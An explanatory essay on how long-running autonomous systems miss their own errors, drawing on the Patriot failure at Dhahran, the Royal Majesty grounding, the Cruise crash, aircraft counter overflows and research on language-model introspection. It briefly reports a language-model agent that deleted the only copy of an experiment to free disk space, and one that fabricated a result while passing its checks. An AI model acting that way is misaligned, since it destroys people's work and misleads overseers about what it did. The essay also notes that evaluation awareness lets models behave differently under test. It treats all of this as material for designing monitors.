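# Self-monitoring and error detection in long-running autonomous systems

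## How a system can be wrong for a long time without noticing

Self-monitoring means that a system checks its own state and behaviour. It matters most for systems that carry out a task over hours, days or months while nobody directs each step, such as air-defence batteries, ships' autopilots, driverless cars, trading programs and language-model agents (language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results). Any of these systems can make a mistake, fail to detect it, and keep acting on it. Engineers study this problem as part of dependability, the field concerned with when people can justifiably trust a system to do its job. A well-documented example of such a mistake comes from the Gulf War of 1991.

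### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud short-range ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Six batteries of Patriot surface-to-air missiles protected the airfields and seaports there, but Alpha Battery, which covered the air base, did not fire. It had been running for over 100 hours without a restart. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office report based on a review of the program code and the Army's own analyses, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

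To confirm a target, Patriot's radar first scans its whole beam. When it picks up an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate where the object should appear next, a region called the range gate. From then on, the computer processes only echoes from inside the gate. An object found there counts as a confirmed Scud. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Sağlam, 2016), a seminar paper that reconstructs the case, explains that if the gate is empty, the computer treats the original detection as false and drops it.

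Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, starting from zero when the crew switched the system on. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no finite form, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). Each tick therefore lost

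0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

A hundred hours contain 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, so an error of 0.000000095 seconds per tick adds up to about 0.34 seconds. According to GAO, this shifts the range gate by 687 metres. The table gives GAO's values for three running times. The last column scales up the 20 per cent shift that Israeli crews had recorded at eight hours.

| Running time | Ticks | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
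|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | about 250% |

The distances imply a Scud speed of 2,000 metres per second, but the same GAO report gives the speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours is about 575 metres, which agrees with Skeel's "more than half a kilometer". Patriot officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent, so Alpha Battery was far past the limit on either figure.

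Skeel also noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking a missile requires the time *between* two radar pulses, and an error that affects both times equally should almost vanish when the program subtracts one from the other. If the true times are t₁ and t₂ and the program converts both with the truncated constant, it gets (1 − ε)t₁ and (1 − ε)t₂, where ε is 2⁻²⁰, roughly one part in a million. The difference is (1 − ε)(t₂ − t₁). For pulses one second apart, the error is about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

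The cancellation failed because of an earlier improvement. When programmers adapted the twenty-year-old software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The program then subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one:

t₂ − (1 − ε)t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁.

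The extra term εt₁ grows with the time since the last restart, regardless of the interval between the pulses, and reaches 0.3433 seconds at 100 hours. Skeel credits this to "further inquiries" without naming the people he asked. His account, unlike GAO's, explains why an error in absolute time should disturb a calculation that needs only an interval. If he is right, the inaccuracy was harmless until an incomplete repair made it dangerous.

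The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the strike. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. With a tracking limit of 50 per cent, the longest safe running time was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to work out such a limit. They regarded the Israeli experience as atypical and assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

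Corrected Patriot software was released on 16 February 1991. On 21 February the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming, but it did not say how many hours were too long. According to Sağlam, the cassettes with the software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, without the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the Scud attack. If the crew had known the 20-hour limit, they could have kept the gate close to its target without the new software by restarting Patriot every few hours. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero.

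The numbers came from Israel because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries. US commanders had portable recorders available, which were their best means of finding a slow error, but decided against using them because they believed a recorder could cause an unexpected shutdown.

### Fault, error, failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as a bug or a bad sensor. An error is the wrong internal state or decision that the fault produces. A failure is the wrong behaviour that others see. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account, in which an error spreads through the system's state and causes a failure when it reaches the service that users receive. Many errors never reach that service. At Dhahran, the faults were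 the truncated constant and the missing calls to the new routine. The error was an elapsed time 0.34 seconds too long and a misplaced range gate, and the failure was that no interceptor was launched.

The failure was also silent, with no alarm, error message or other visible sign. Alpha Battery's operators were expecting the Scud because a unit further forward had tracked it, but according to Sağlam their screens showed no sign of it. A battery that has lost its target looks the same as one with nothing to shoot at. (Avižienis and colleagues would call this an "unsignaled failure"; they reserve "silent" for a system that delivers nothing.) Patriot has also made the opposite error, which is far more visible. In 2003 a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C over Iraq and killed its pilot, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

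A run is one stretch of operation from start to stop or restart. Alpha Battery's last run before the strike had lasted more than 100 hours, and the clock error had been present since the run began.

A monitor is a component, model or person that watches a system and can raise an alarm. The operators at Dhahran were monitors, but their display gave them no reason to raise an alarm. The people who read the Israeli recordings were also monitors, and they noticed the problem in time. A data recorder alone is not a monitor, because it alerts nobody.

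An override is any means by which a person or another component stops, corrects or replaces the system's action. The crew could have used the power switch as an override, but they had no reason to. An override is nearly useless without a monitor to prompt its use.

### Four ways in which errors escape notice

Dhahran combined several mechanisms that also occur separately.

Small errors can add up while each stays below any alarm threshold. The keepers of a stock index truncated its value to three decimal places at every recalculation. OneStopGATE's *Round off Error*, a page on a study site and not a primary source, reports that after 22 months the index stood at 524.881 when its true value was 1009.811. Each truncation loses 0.0005 points on average, so a loss of 485 points takes roughly a million recalculations. A check that compared each value with the previous one would have passed every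 time. The errors accumulated because truncation always errs downward, whereas with rounding to the nearest value, most of them would have offset each other.

Abrupt errors are harder to miss than gradual ones. *Disasters due to rounding error*, from the University of Texas, recounts how the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for 36 seconds in June 1996 before a problem in its motion-tracking unit sent it off course and it destroyed itself. The failure was obvious, unlike the much smaller error in each tick of Patriot's clock.

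An error can also appear because a system is running outside its operating envelope, the stated conditions (such as running time and area) for which designers built it. Patriot's designers built it to counter Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected a battery to operate for only a few hours at one location before moving. In the Gulf War, crews set it up in permanent positions and used it against missiles that flew at about Mach 5.

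The higher target speed and the longer running time both increased the same error, because the gate shifts by the target's speed multiplied by the clock error. After four hours of running, a battery with the same mixed conversion would misplace the gate for a Mach 2 aircraft by about nine metres. At 2.5 times the speed and 25 times the running time, the shift is 575 metres, even though no component has broken. A test within the system's intended operating limits would have found almost nothing, and GAO describes no mechanism in the battery that compared the length of the run with a limit. Only people knew that Patriot was a system for short runs, and some of them assumed that everybody else was acting on that knowledge.

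A check won't catch an error if it uses the same faulty data as the action it checks. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite position when an antenna cable came loose, and its GPS unit began estimating the position from the ship's compass heading and speed. The autopilot checked that estimate against its own, which it calculated from the same heading and speed. The two estimates therefore agreed while the ship drifted 17 miles off course and ran aground near Nantucket.

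*Safety Recommendation* (1995), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the ship's position alarm failed to detect the error. The autopilot continuously estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed, a method called dead reckoning that takes no account of wind or current. It sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from this estimate by more than 200 metres. This was a sensible comparison of two sources while the GPS antenna worked. Once the GPS unit had fallen back on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same calculation, so comparing them could not reveal the ship's drift. The ship drifted at an average of about half a mile an hour for more than 30 hours. A comparison with its true position would have exceeded the 200-metre limit within roughly a quarter of an hour.

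The correct information was on board the whole time. The GPS unit marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check the mark. A separate radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, showed the right position when the officers looked at it after the grounding. The autopilot could use GPS or Loran-C as its input, but only one at a time. The NTSB called the result a "silent" failure mode and concluded that a systematic analysis of possible failures would probably have exposed it beforehand.

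A common-cause error affects both the system and its monitor, so the monitor misses it. Avižienis and colleagues state that faults with a common cause tend to produce similar errors, which the detection mechanism in use cannot tell apart. A second check is then much less useful than its separate record suggests, because the chance that both checks miss an error can be far higher than the product of their individual miss rates.

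Finally, a system may pass its test despite having made a serious mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project passed its test, and the run counted as solved.

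The test correctly showed that the project worked, but it was not designed to detect the loss, so a supervisor who read only the scores would have had no reason to open the record of that run. In a second run that Rahman and colleagues describe, the agent fabricated a result that it should have computed, and the check passed again. A similar failure occurred at Dhahran. The computer followed a rule that an empty range gate means a spurious detection, which is correct whenever the gate is in the right place. The gate was in the wrong place, so the computer found it empty and dropped the Scud.

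### Why running time matters

The simplest reason is that errors accumulate. Patriot's clock error grew in direct proportion to its running time. GAO put the resulting shift after one hour at 7 metres, about a twentieth of the shift at which the system would lose a Scud, so an hour-long test of a freshly started battery would have shown a working system. The Army ran an endurance test on the software after the war. Limiting the length of each run is a simple protection against this type of error because it limits how large the error can grow.

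Restarts help much less when later decisions build on earlier ones. In dead reckoning, each new position is calculated from the last estimate, so errors from wind and current carry over. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot steered by these estimates and took the ship off course, and rebooting it would not have moved the ship back. Language-model agents also carry their mistakes forward. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. Some effects of an early mistake, such as a deleted directory, remain after the run ends.

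Meanwhile, supervisors become less vigilant. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS unit switched to dead reckoning about 52 minutes after departure, and the NTSB later blamed the officers' "inadequate monitoring" for letting the course error grow. One watch officer testified that he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The same officer twice reported sighting a buoy he had not seen, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. For the last three hours, the water under the ship was abnormally shallow, but the officers did not use the depth alarm that could have alerted them.

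The NTSB also linked the officers' performance to poorly designed equipment and a poor layout of displays on the bridge. When the GPS unit lost the satellite signal, it gave a series of wristwatch-like chirps that lasted less than a second in total. The ship was still almost exactly on course then. By the following evening it was miles off course, and the GPS unit's only remaining warning was a pair of abbreviations on a small screen behind a wall, 15 feet from where the officers stood.

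## Deciding what the system must know about itself and its surroundings

At Dhahran, the Patriot battery's clock held the time since the last restart, but nothing in the battery compared that time with a limit. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS unit marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not use this marking. Both systems already had the information that would have exposed the error, so a requirement only to have that information would have changed nothing. A useful requirement also specifies what the system must infer from the information and how far ahead it must predict.

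### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, comprehension is understanding what they mean for the task, and projection is predicting what will happen next. She developed the scheme for people such as pilots, but the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published while she was the service's chief scientist, also applies it to machines. For both the airman and the machine, the report lists data validity and current goals under perception, the ability to perform assigned tasks under comprehension, and plans and expected actions under projection.

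In engineering, a machine "knows" a fact if the software that chooses its actions has the fact and can act differently because of it. To detect its own errors, a machine needs to know about four subjects.

| Subject | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and running time | Hours since restart; age and validity of each input | Whether the outputs are still accurate enough to use | When the error will pass the tolerable limit |
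| Operating envelope | Speed, area, weather, type of object | Whether these lie within the conditions the design allows | Whether the next hour or manoeuvre will lead outside them |
| Effects of past actions | What the machine did and what changed afterwards | Whether the change was the intended one | What will follow if it carries on |
| What operators count as wrong | Current orders and prohibitions | Whether the present action breaks one | Whether the plan will break one |

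For Patriot, perception would have meant registering that the system had been running for 100 hours, and comprehension would have meant recognizing that this was far past the 20-hour limit. With projection, the battery could have warned its crew at hour eight that it would lose its targets in another 12 hours.

The operating envelope only helps if someone writes it down as limits that software can test. The Air Force document recommends that health-monitoring software check whether the assumptions behind a machine's design still hold. The assumption that Patriot would run only briefly never became a number in the program. Software needs a limit such as "less than 20 hours since restart" to trigger an alarm, because it can't test a description as vague as "short deployments".

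Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that a complex machine can enter too many combinations of inputs, memory and mission for anyone to test them all, or even a representative sample. A machine can therefore be within every limit of a precise envelope and still face a combination that nobody has tested.

Sensors do not measure what operators count as wrong. The language-model agent that deleted an experiment to free disk space correctly detected that the disk was full, but it had no check for whether the directory was valuable to somebody.

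AI researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a language model's knowledge that it is a model and that it may be undergoing a test. *Latent Introspection* (2026) notes that this "evaluation awareness" increasingly complicates the assessment of leading models, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Only Endsley's sense of the term is relevant to whether a system can notice its errors. A model may recognise a test and still miss its own mistakes, and a ship's autopilot could detect a bad position without any representation of being an autopilot.

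### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's *Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2023) gives the sequence of events to fractions of a second, though it relies on data that Cruise supplied and the public copy is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's report with a law firm's parallel inquiry.

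The autonomous car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. She crossed its lane against the signal and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the autonomous car did. The car's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own route, but did not check whether the Nissan might hit her.

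The Nissan threw her into the car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. By then the software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently, but it detected that the space ahead was occupied and began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, which cut the car's speed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

The collision detector then registered an impact. It used the latest tracking data for nearby objects to work out which side of the car had been hit. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar (laser range-finding) sensors, which detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The detector placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

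Because of this error, the car followed the response Cruise had programmed for a side impact, which was to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane when it halted 1.78 seconds after the impact, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. The car set off again 0.05 seconds after halting and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

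A check on the car's wheels made it stop. As her body resisted the car's motion, the left rear wheel's rotation diverged from that of the others. About 5.8 seconds after the false side-impact reading, this mismatch put the car into a "degraded state", which triggered a stop. The car came to rest three seconds later. The check used no information about a person. Without the check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

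Awareness failed at every level, but some failures had more effect than others. Projection failed before the impact, when the software did not anticipate that the Nissan would hit her. Exponent concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to that collision. But Exponent's own calculation shows that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the impact, and the Nissan hit her two seconds before that point. Koopman's view that the car had time to stop fits the calculation better.

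After the impact, a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The failure to label her as a pedestrian did not change the car's response, because Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. However, the software had her location wrong.

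The car tracked a person until another vehicle hit her, then lost track of her. It detected an obstacle in its lane, struck it, and recorded an anti-lock braking event as a front wheel went over it. The decisive failure was that no part of the software combined these facts to conclude that somebody might be under the car. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

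A check for broken parts would have found nothing. Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and the car was not in a degraded state before the crash. The car lacked information about what its own action had done. Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the description quoted by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. That condition was outside the detector's working range, and the car had no means of recognising it.

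### Estimating its own competence

A machine also needs a measure of how reliable its conclusions are. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, the judgments it makes with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. To test this, engineers group past judgments by stated confidence and count the errors in each group.

Calibration describes how well confidence matches accuracy across a group of cases. A camera system that labels 10,000 objects a night with a well-calibrated confidence of 99.9 per cent will get about ten of them wrong, and the score will not show which ten. Calibration also depends on the test conditions. Sparrow and colleagues expect that the mix of situations an autonomous system will meet is usually unknown, so calibration measured in testing may not hold in use.

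A confident prediction can be correct and still be a poor basis for action. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane before the car arrived. She did leave it, but the Nissan then threw her back into the lane.

Robotics researchers use the term "machine self-confidence" for a broader estimate of whether a robot can complete its assigned task, given its condition, its model of the world and the quality of its planning. One way to produce the estimate is to simulate the task many times from the current state. If a vehicle gets home with enough charge in 930 of 1,000 simulated trips, its score is 93 per cent.

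The simulation's score is reliable only if its model is accurate. If mud doubles the vehicle's energy use but the model assumes dry ground, the score stays at 93 per cent. The system therefore needs a second score, based on how well the model has recently predicted the sensor readings. Patriot would have needed this second score, because a simulation with the same faulty time conversion could have predicted success.

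### Can language models report their internal states?

An operator could ask a language-model agent whether something is wrong. The answer is useful only if it depends on the model's actual state, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers tested whether it does.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a known state in Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether they reported it. Lindsey first recorded a model's activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, while it responded to "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 words. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represents the word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one, while adding this pattern to its activations. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, said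 yes, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best-performing network layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which suggests that they were not just making it agreeable. In some failed trials, the model denied detecting an injected thought while writing about the injected concept. For example, when the concept was "ocean", it replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

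An alarm with this success rate would miss four errors in five. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would mean as many as 43 false alarms a day for a check that runs every minute.

Detection also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20 to 42 per cent under injection, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. The effect was even weaker in *Latent Introspection*, where the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent when the model was asked a simple question about injection. Real faults come without an explanation of what to look for, so these results are probably the better guide to practice.

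Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successes show introspection. They require that the report depend on internal information that can't be recovered from the input, and that the model represent something about its own state rather than merely react to it. To test the second condition, they added trials in which a prompt pushed the model towards a concept but left its activations unaltered by injection. Four openly available models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, not that someone had altered their internal state.

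This objection is less damaging for error detection than it sounds, because a detector of unusual states can be a useful alarm whether or not it counts as introspection. But the alarm is a poor guide to the cause, so an operator cannot tell from it whether to restart the model or inspect its input. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise describes models as much better at detecting that an intervention happened than at identifying what it was.

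The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that evidence is mixed on whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could learn. It cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. However, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts tests in which models tried to report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. Their answers followed the style of the text they had just written, and a different model judged the temperature just as well from the same text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about equally well.

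Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models in the experiment, so the rates may rise. But a model that detects an injected word may still miss a mistake in its own work. For now, no requirement should rely on a model's self-report as the only source for a fact.

### Writing the requirement

A practical procedure starts from the actions that could do harm and works back to the sensors.

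1. List the actions that the machine cannot undo and the outcomes that operators will not accept. For each, write down what must be true before the machine acts. Koopman's lesson from the Cruise crash is a good model: after a collision, the car must not move until it has established where every nearby person is, including anyone underneath.
2. Turn each condition into a measurable limit, including one on running time. If an error grows steadily, as Patriot's did, one recorded shift is enough to calculate the longest safe run, from which a cautious engineer would subtract a margin.
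3. State what the software must do with the fact: receive it, interpret it or project it forward.
4. Name the source and trace it back to the physical sensor. Then find another source that shares no sensor, clock, map or calculation with it.
5. Set the longest acceptable detection delay. This is the time from error to harm, minus the time the machine needs to reach a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. If nothing is left after the subtraction, an alarm will come too late and the check must precede the action. The Cruise car moved off 0.05 seconds after halting, so only a check before the movement could have protected the pedestrian.
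6. Decide what happens when a fact is missing or out of date, or when two sources disagree. For an irreversible action, the machine should treat "unknown" as "no".

The drawback of the last rule is that a machine that waits whenever it is uncertain will wait often. Cruise had already drawn criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to design its cars to pull over so quickly.

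Suppose an unarmed vehicle patrols the fence of a storage depot at 5 km/h during 12-hour nights, opening and closing gates on its way. Its requirements might look like this.

| What the vehicle must know | Where the information comes from | Independent source that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| It has run for less than 12 hours since restart | Onboard clock | Start time in the control room's log |
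| It is within 10 metres of its planned route | Satellite receiver and wheel rotation | Surveyed markers on the fence, read by a short-range scanner |
| Its camera images are current | Time stamp on each image | A coded light on the fence that changes on the control room's schedule |
| Visibility is good enough for its sensors | Contrast in the camera images | The depot's weather station |
| It has enough charge to return | Battery's own estimate | Energy that the charging station supplied after earlier patrols |
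| It has not struck anything | Accelerometer and bumper switches | Fixed cameras along the fence |
| Nobody is beside or beneath it before it moves | Lidar and cameras | Pressure-sensitive skirt around the underside |
| The gate it closed is shut | Record of its own command | Switch on the gate |
| Tonight's forbidden areas and exceptions | Orders loaded at the start | Confirmation from the supervisor on duty |

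The position row shows how to derive a schedule from a limit. If the distance measured from wheel rotation is wrong by 1 per cent, the vehicle's estimated position could be off by 10 metres after one kilometre, which takes 12 minutes at 5 km/h. The vehicle therefore needs to read a marker at least every 12 minutes whenever satellite reception fails. Without markers, the error could reach 600 metres over a full night's 60 kilometres.

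Wheel rotation would not work as the independent source for position. If the vehicle loses the satellite signal and falls back on counting wheel turns, both positions would come from the same source, and comparing them would be as uninformative as the comparison on the *Royal Majesty*. The gate row has a similar problem, since a record of the command to close a gate proves only that the vehicle sent the command.

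### Whether the machine needs the knowledge itself

An outside monitor, rather than the vehicle, could track some of these facts. For example, a person timing Patriot's operation with a watch could have enforced its 20-hour limit.

The main argument for keeping the knowledge on board is speed. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. A link to an outside monitor can also fail, and some evidence, such as the mark on the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS data, exists only inside the machine.

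An outside monitor is useful because common-cause errors can affect both a system and its checks on itself. The Cruise car's collision detector, for example, relied on the car's own faulty tracking data. The temperature experiments also show that a model does not always have an advantage over an outside observer in judging itself.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) go further, arguing in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that such machines cannot share situational awareness with people at all. In their view, machines lack responses varied enough for the situations they meet, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a feedback signal comparable to pain or pleasure. If they are right, people must keep judging what counts as wrong. However, their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and a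 machine can obey a list of forbidden areas without sharing anyone's understanding of them.

An outside monitor still needs information about what happens inside the machine. Sparrow and colleagues point out that when a machine responds wrongly, an observer cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it misperceived the scene, reasoned badly about it or chose a bad action. They call for instruments that record the intermediate steps. They also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time, a pattern that someone watching the whole fleet is better placed to spot than any single machine.

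Koopman's proposal for robotaxis divides the knowledge between the car and remote staff. After a collision with a possible pedestrian, the car would stay put until the staff had assessed the scene. The car would only need to detect that it had hit something, as the Cruise car did, and people would supply the comprehension it lacked. This works because a stationary car on a city street is usually safe. An aircraft heading for the ground cannot wait for advice, so the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System does its own projection. According to the Air Force document, it continuously calculates escape paths, takes control at the last possible instant, and returns control to the pilot once the wings are level.

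## Checking clocks, sensors and slow drift

The simplest internal check tests only whether a program is still running. Checking whether a clock, a sensor or a learned component is still reliable is harder and involves a tradeoff between late alarms and false ones.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer is a counter, often in separate hardware, that runs down to zero. The program must reset it before it reaches zero, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or switches off motors and heaters. The countdown usually lasts between ten milliseconds and about a minute. A heartbeat applies the same idea across a network, with the system sending a short message at fixed intervals and a monitor elsewhere raising an alarm when the messages stop arriving.

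Suppose a vehicle sends a heartbeat every ten seconds over a radio link that loses 1 per cent of messages at random. A monitor that raises the alarm at the first missing message would produce about 86 false alarms a day. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, it would produce about one every four months, but the detection delay (the time from the start of an error to the alarm) rises to between 20 and 30 seconds. Real links lose messages in bursts, for instance when the vehicle is behind a hill, so false alarms would happen more often than every four months.

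A program can be running without doing anything useful. Many computers run a small background program whose only job is to reset the watchdog timer, and it keeps doing so while the main program is stuck. Engineers can make this signal more informative by making it depend on more of the main program's work.

| Where the kick or heartbeat comes from | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
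| A separate background program | The processor is running | The main program has hung |
| The end of the main program's loop | The loop is turning | One task in the loop has stopped |
| A routine that first hears from every task | Every task finished this round | A task finished with a wrong answer |
| A test input with a known answer | The calculation works for that input | Errors that depend on other inputs or on running time |
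| A measure of progress, such as distance covered | The job is moving forward | It is moving in the wrong direction |

Some watchdogs also treat a kick that comes too early as a fault, which catches a program that loops too quickly because it is skipping its work. A watchdog with its own clock keeps running if the processor's clock stops, a failure that would also stop a watchdog sharing that clock.

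Even the check in the last row of the table misses some failures. A progress measure would expose a language-model agent that repeats a failing command all night, even though the agent produces fresh activity every minute. But it would not have caught the agent that deleted an experiment to make room for its project, or the *Royal Majesty*, which made steady progress towards the shoal.

### Restarting before a counter overflows

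A watchdog restarts a computer after something has gone wrong. Operators can also restart it on a schedule, before a known fault takes effect. A common reason is counter overflow. A counter with a fixed number of bits has a largest value, and the next tick after that usually takes it to zero or to a large negative number.

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an order on the Boeing 787, which appeared in the Federal Register (2015). Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a counter in the aircraft's generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power and puts the unit into a failsafe mode. The four main units run the same software. If they had started at the same time, all four would go into failsafe mode together, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current. The order does not give the counter's size, but 248 days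 fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second:

2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 = 248.55 days.

The four units are meant to keep an aircraft safe if one fails. Here all four had the same fault and had started at the same time, so the overflow was a common-cause error. Failsafe mode is sensible for a single generator, but it is dangerous when all four enter it at once.

The FAA required operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour of work and cost $85. Two intervals come to 240 days, so an operator who missed one power-off would still have had eight days left. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then gave operators 12 months to install corrected software, after which they could stop the power-offs.

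The 120-day schedule did not cover other limits in the same aircraft. In 2016 the FAA ordered operators to cycle the power because all three flight control modules might reset at once after 22 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) added a third limit, which concerned a monitor.

| Part of the 787 | Continuous power | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control modules | 22 days | All three reset together |
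| Stale-data monitor | 51 days | Old data can pass as valid |
| Generator control units | 248 days | The aircraft loses all alternating current |

The stale-data monitor checks the age of messages on the network that carries airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine data. After 51 days this check may stop without warning the crew. If a network switch then fails, both pilots' displays could show an old airspeed as current, and the stall warning could also be missing. So the kind of check that the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot lacked can also fail silently. A restart schedule therefore has to stay within the shortest known limit, with a margin for undiscovered limits.

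Restarting a system clears only the data it doesn't keep across restarts. NASA's comet probe Deep Impact finished its main mission within six months of its launch in January 2005 and was still working eight years later. Controllers last heard from it on 8 August 2013. *Team Attempts to Restore Communications* (2013), a status report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives their theory that the probe's computers were rebooting continuously and no longer firing the thrusters to hold its orientation. Without the thrusters, its antennas and fixed solar panels could point in any direction.

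Ten days later, JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) reported that the exact cause was unknown, but that analysis had found "a potential problem with computer time tagging". Michael A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, told Clark (*NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission*, 2013) that the on-board time had overflowed and caused a cycle of reboots. According to Vergano (*NASA Declares End to Deep Impact Comet Mission*, 2013), he also said that the probe's fault-protection software would have misread any date after 11 August 2013.

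That date supports him. A 32-bit counter of tenths of a second, starting on 1 January 2000, overflows after 2³² ÷ 10 ÷ 86,400 = 4,971 days, on 11 August 2013. NASA has not published this calculation, and nobody could inspect the probe, so the overflow remains a likely but unconfirmed cause.

The 787's counter measures time since power-on, so switching the power off resets it to zero. Deep Impact's software was reading the date, which a reboot does not change, so it would misread the date and reboot again. A simple protection is to count the restarts. For example, after the third in an hour, the computer would stop restarting and enter a minimal mode that keeps the solar panels facing the sun, listens for commands and ignores the check that keeps triggering restarts.

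### Residuals and thresholds

Engineers can calculate when a counter of known size will overflow, but not when a pump or sensor will fail. To detect those faults, they compare sensor readings with the values a model of the system predicts, and call the difference the residual.

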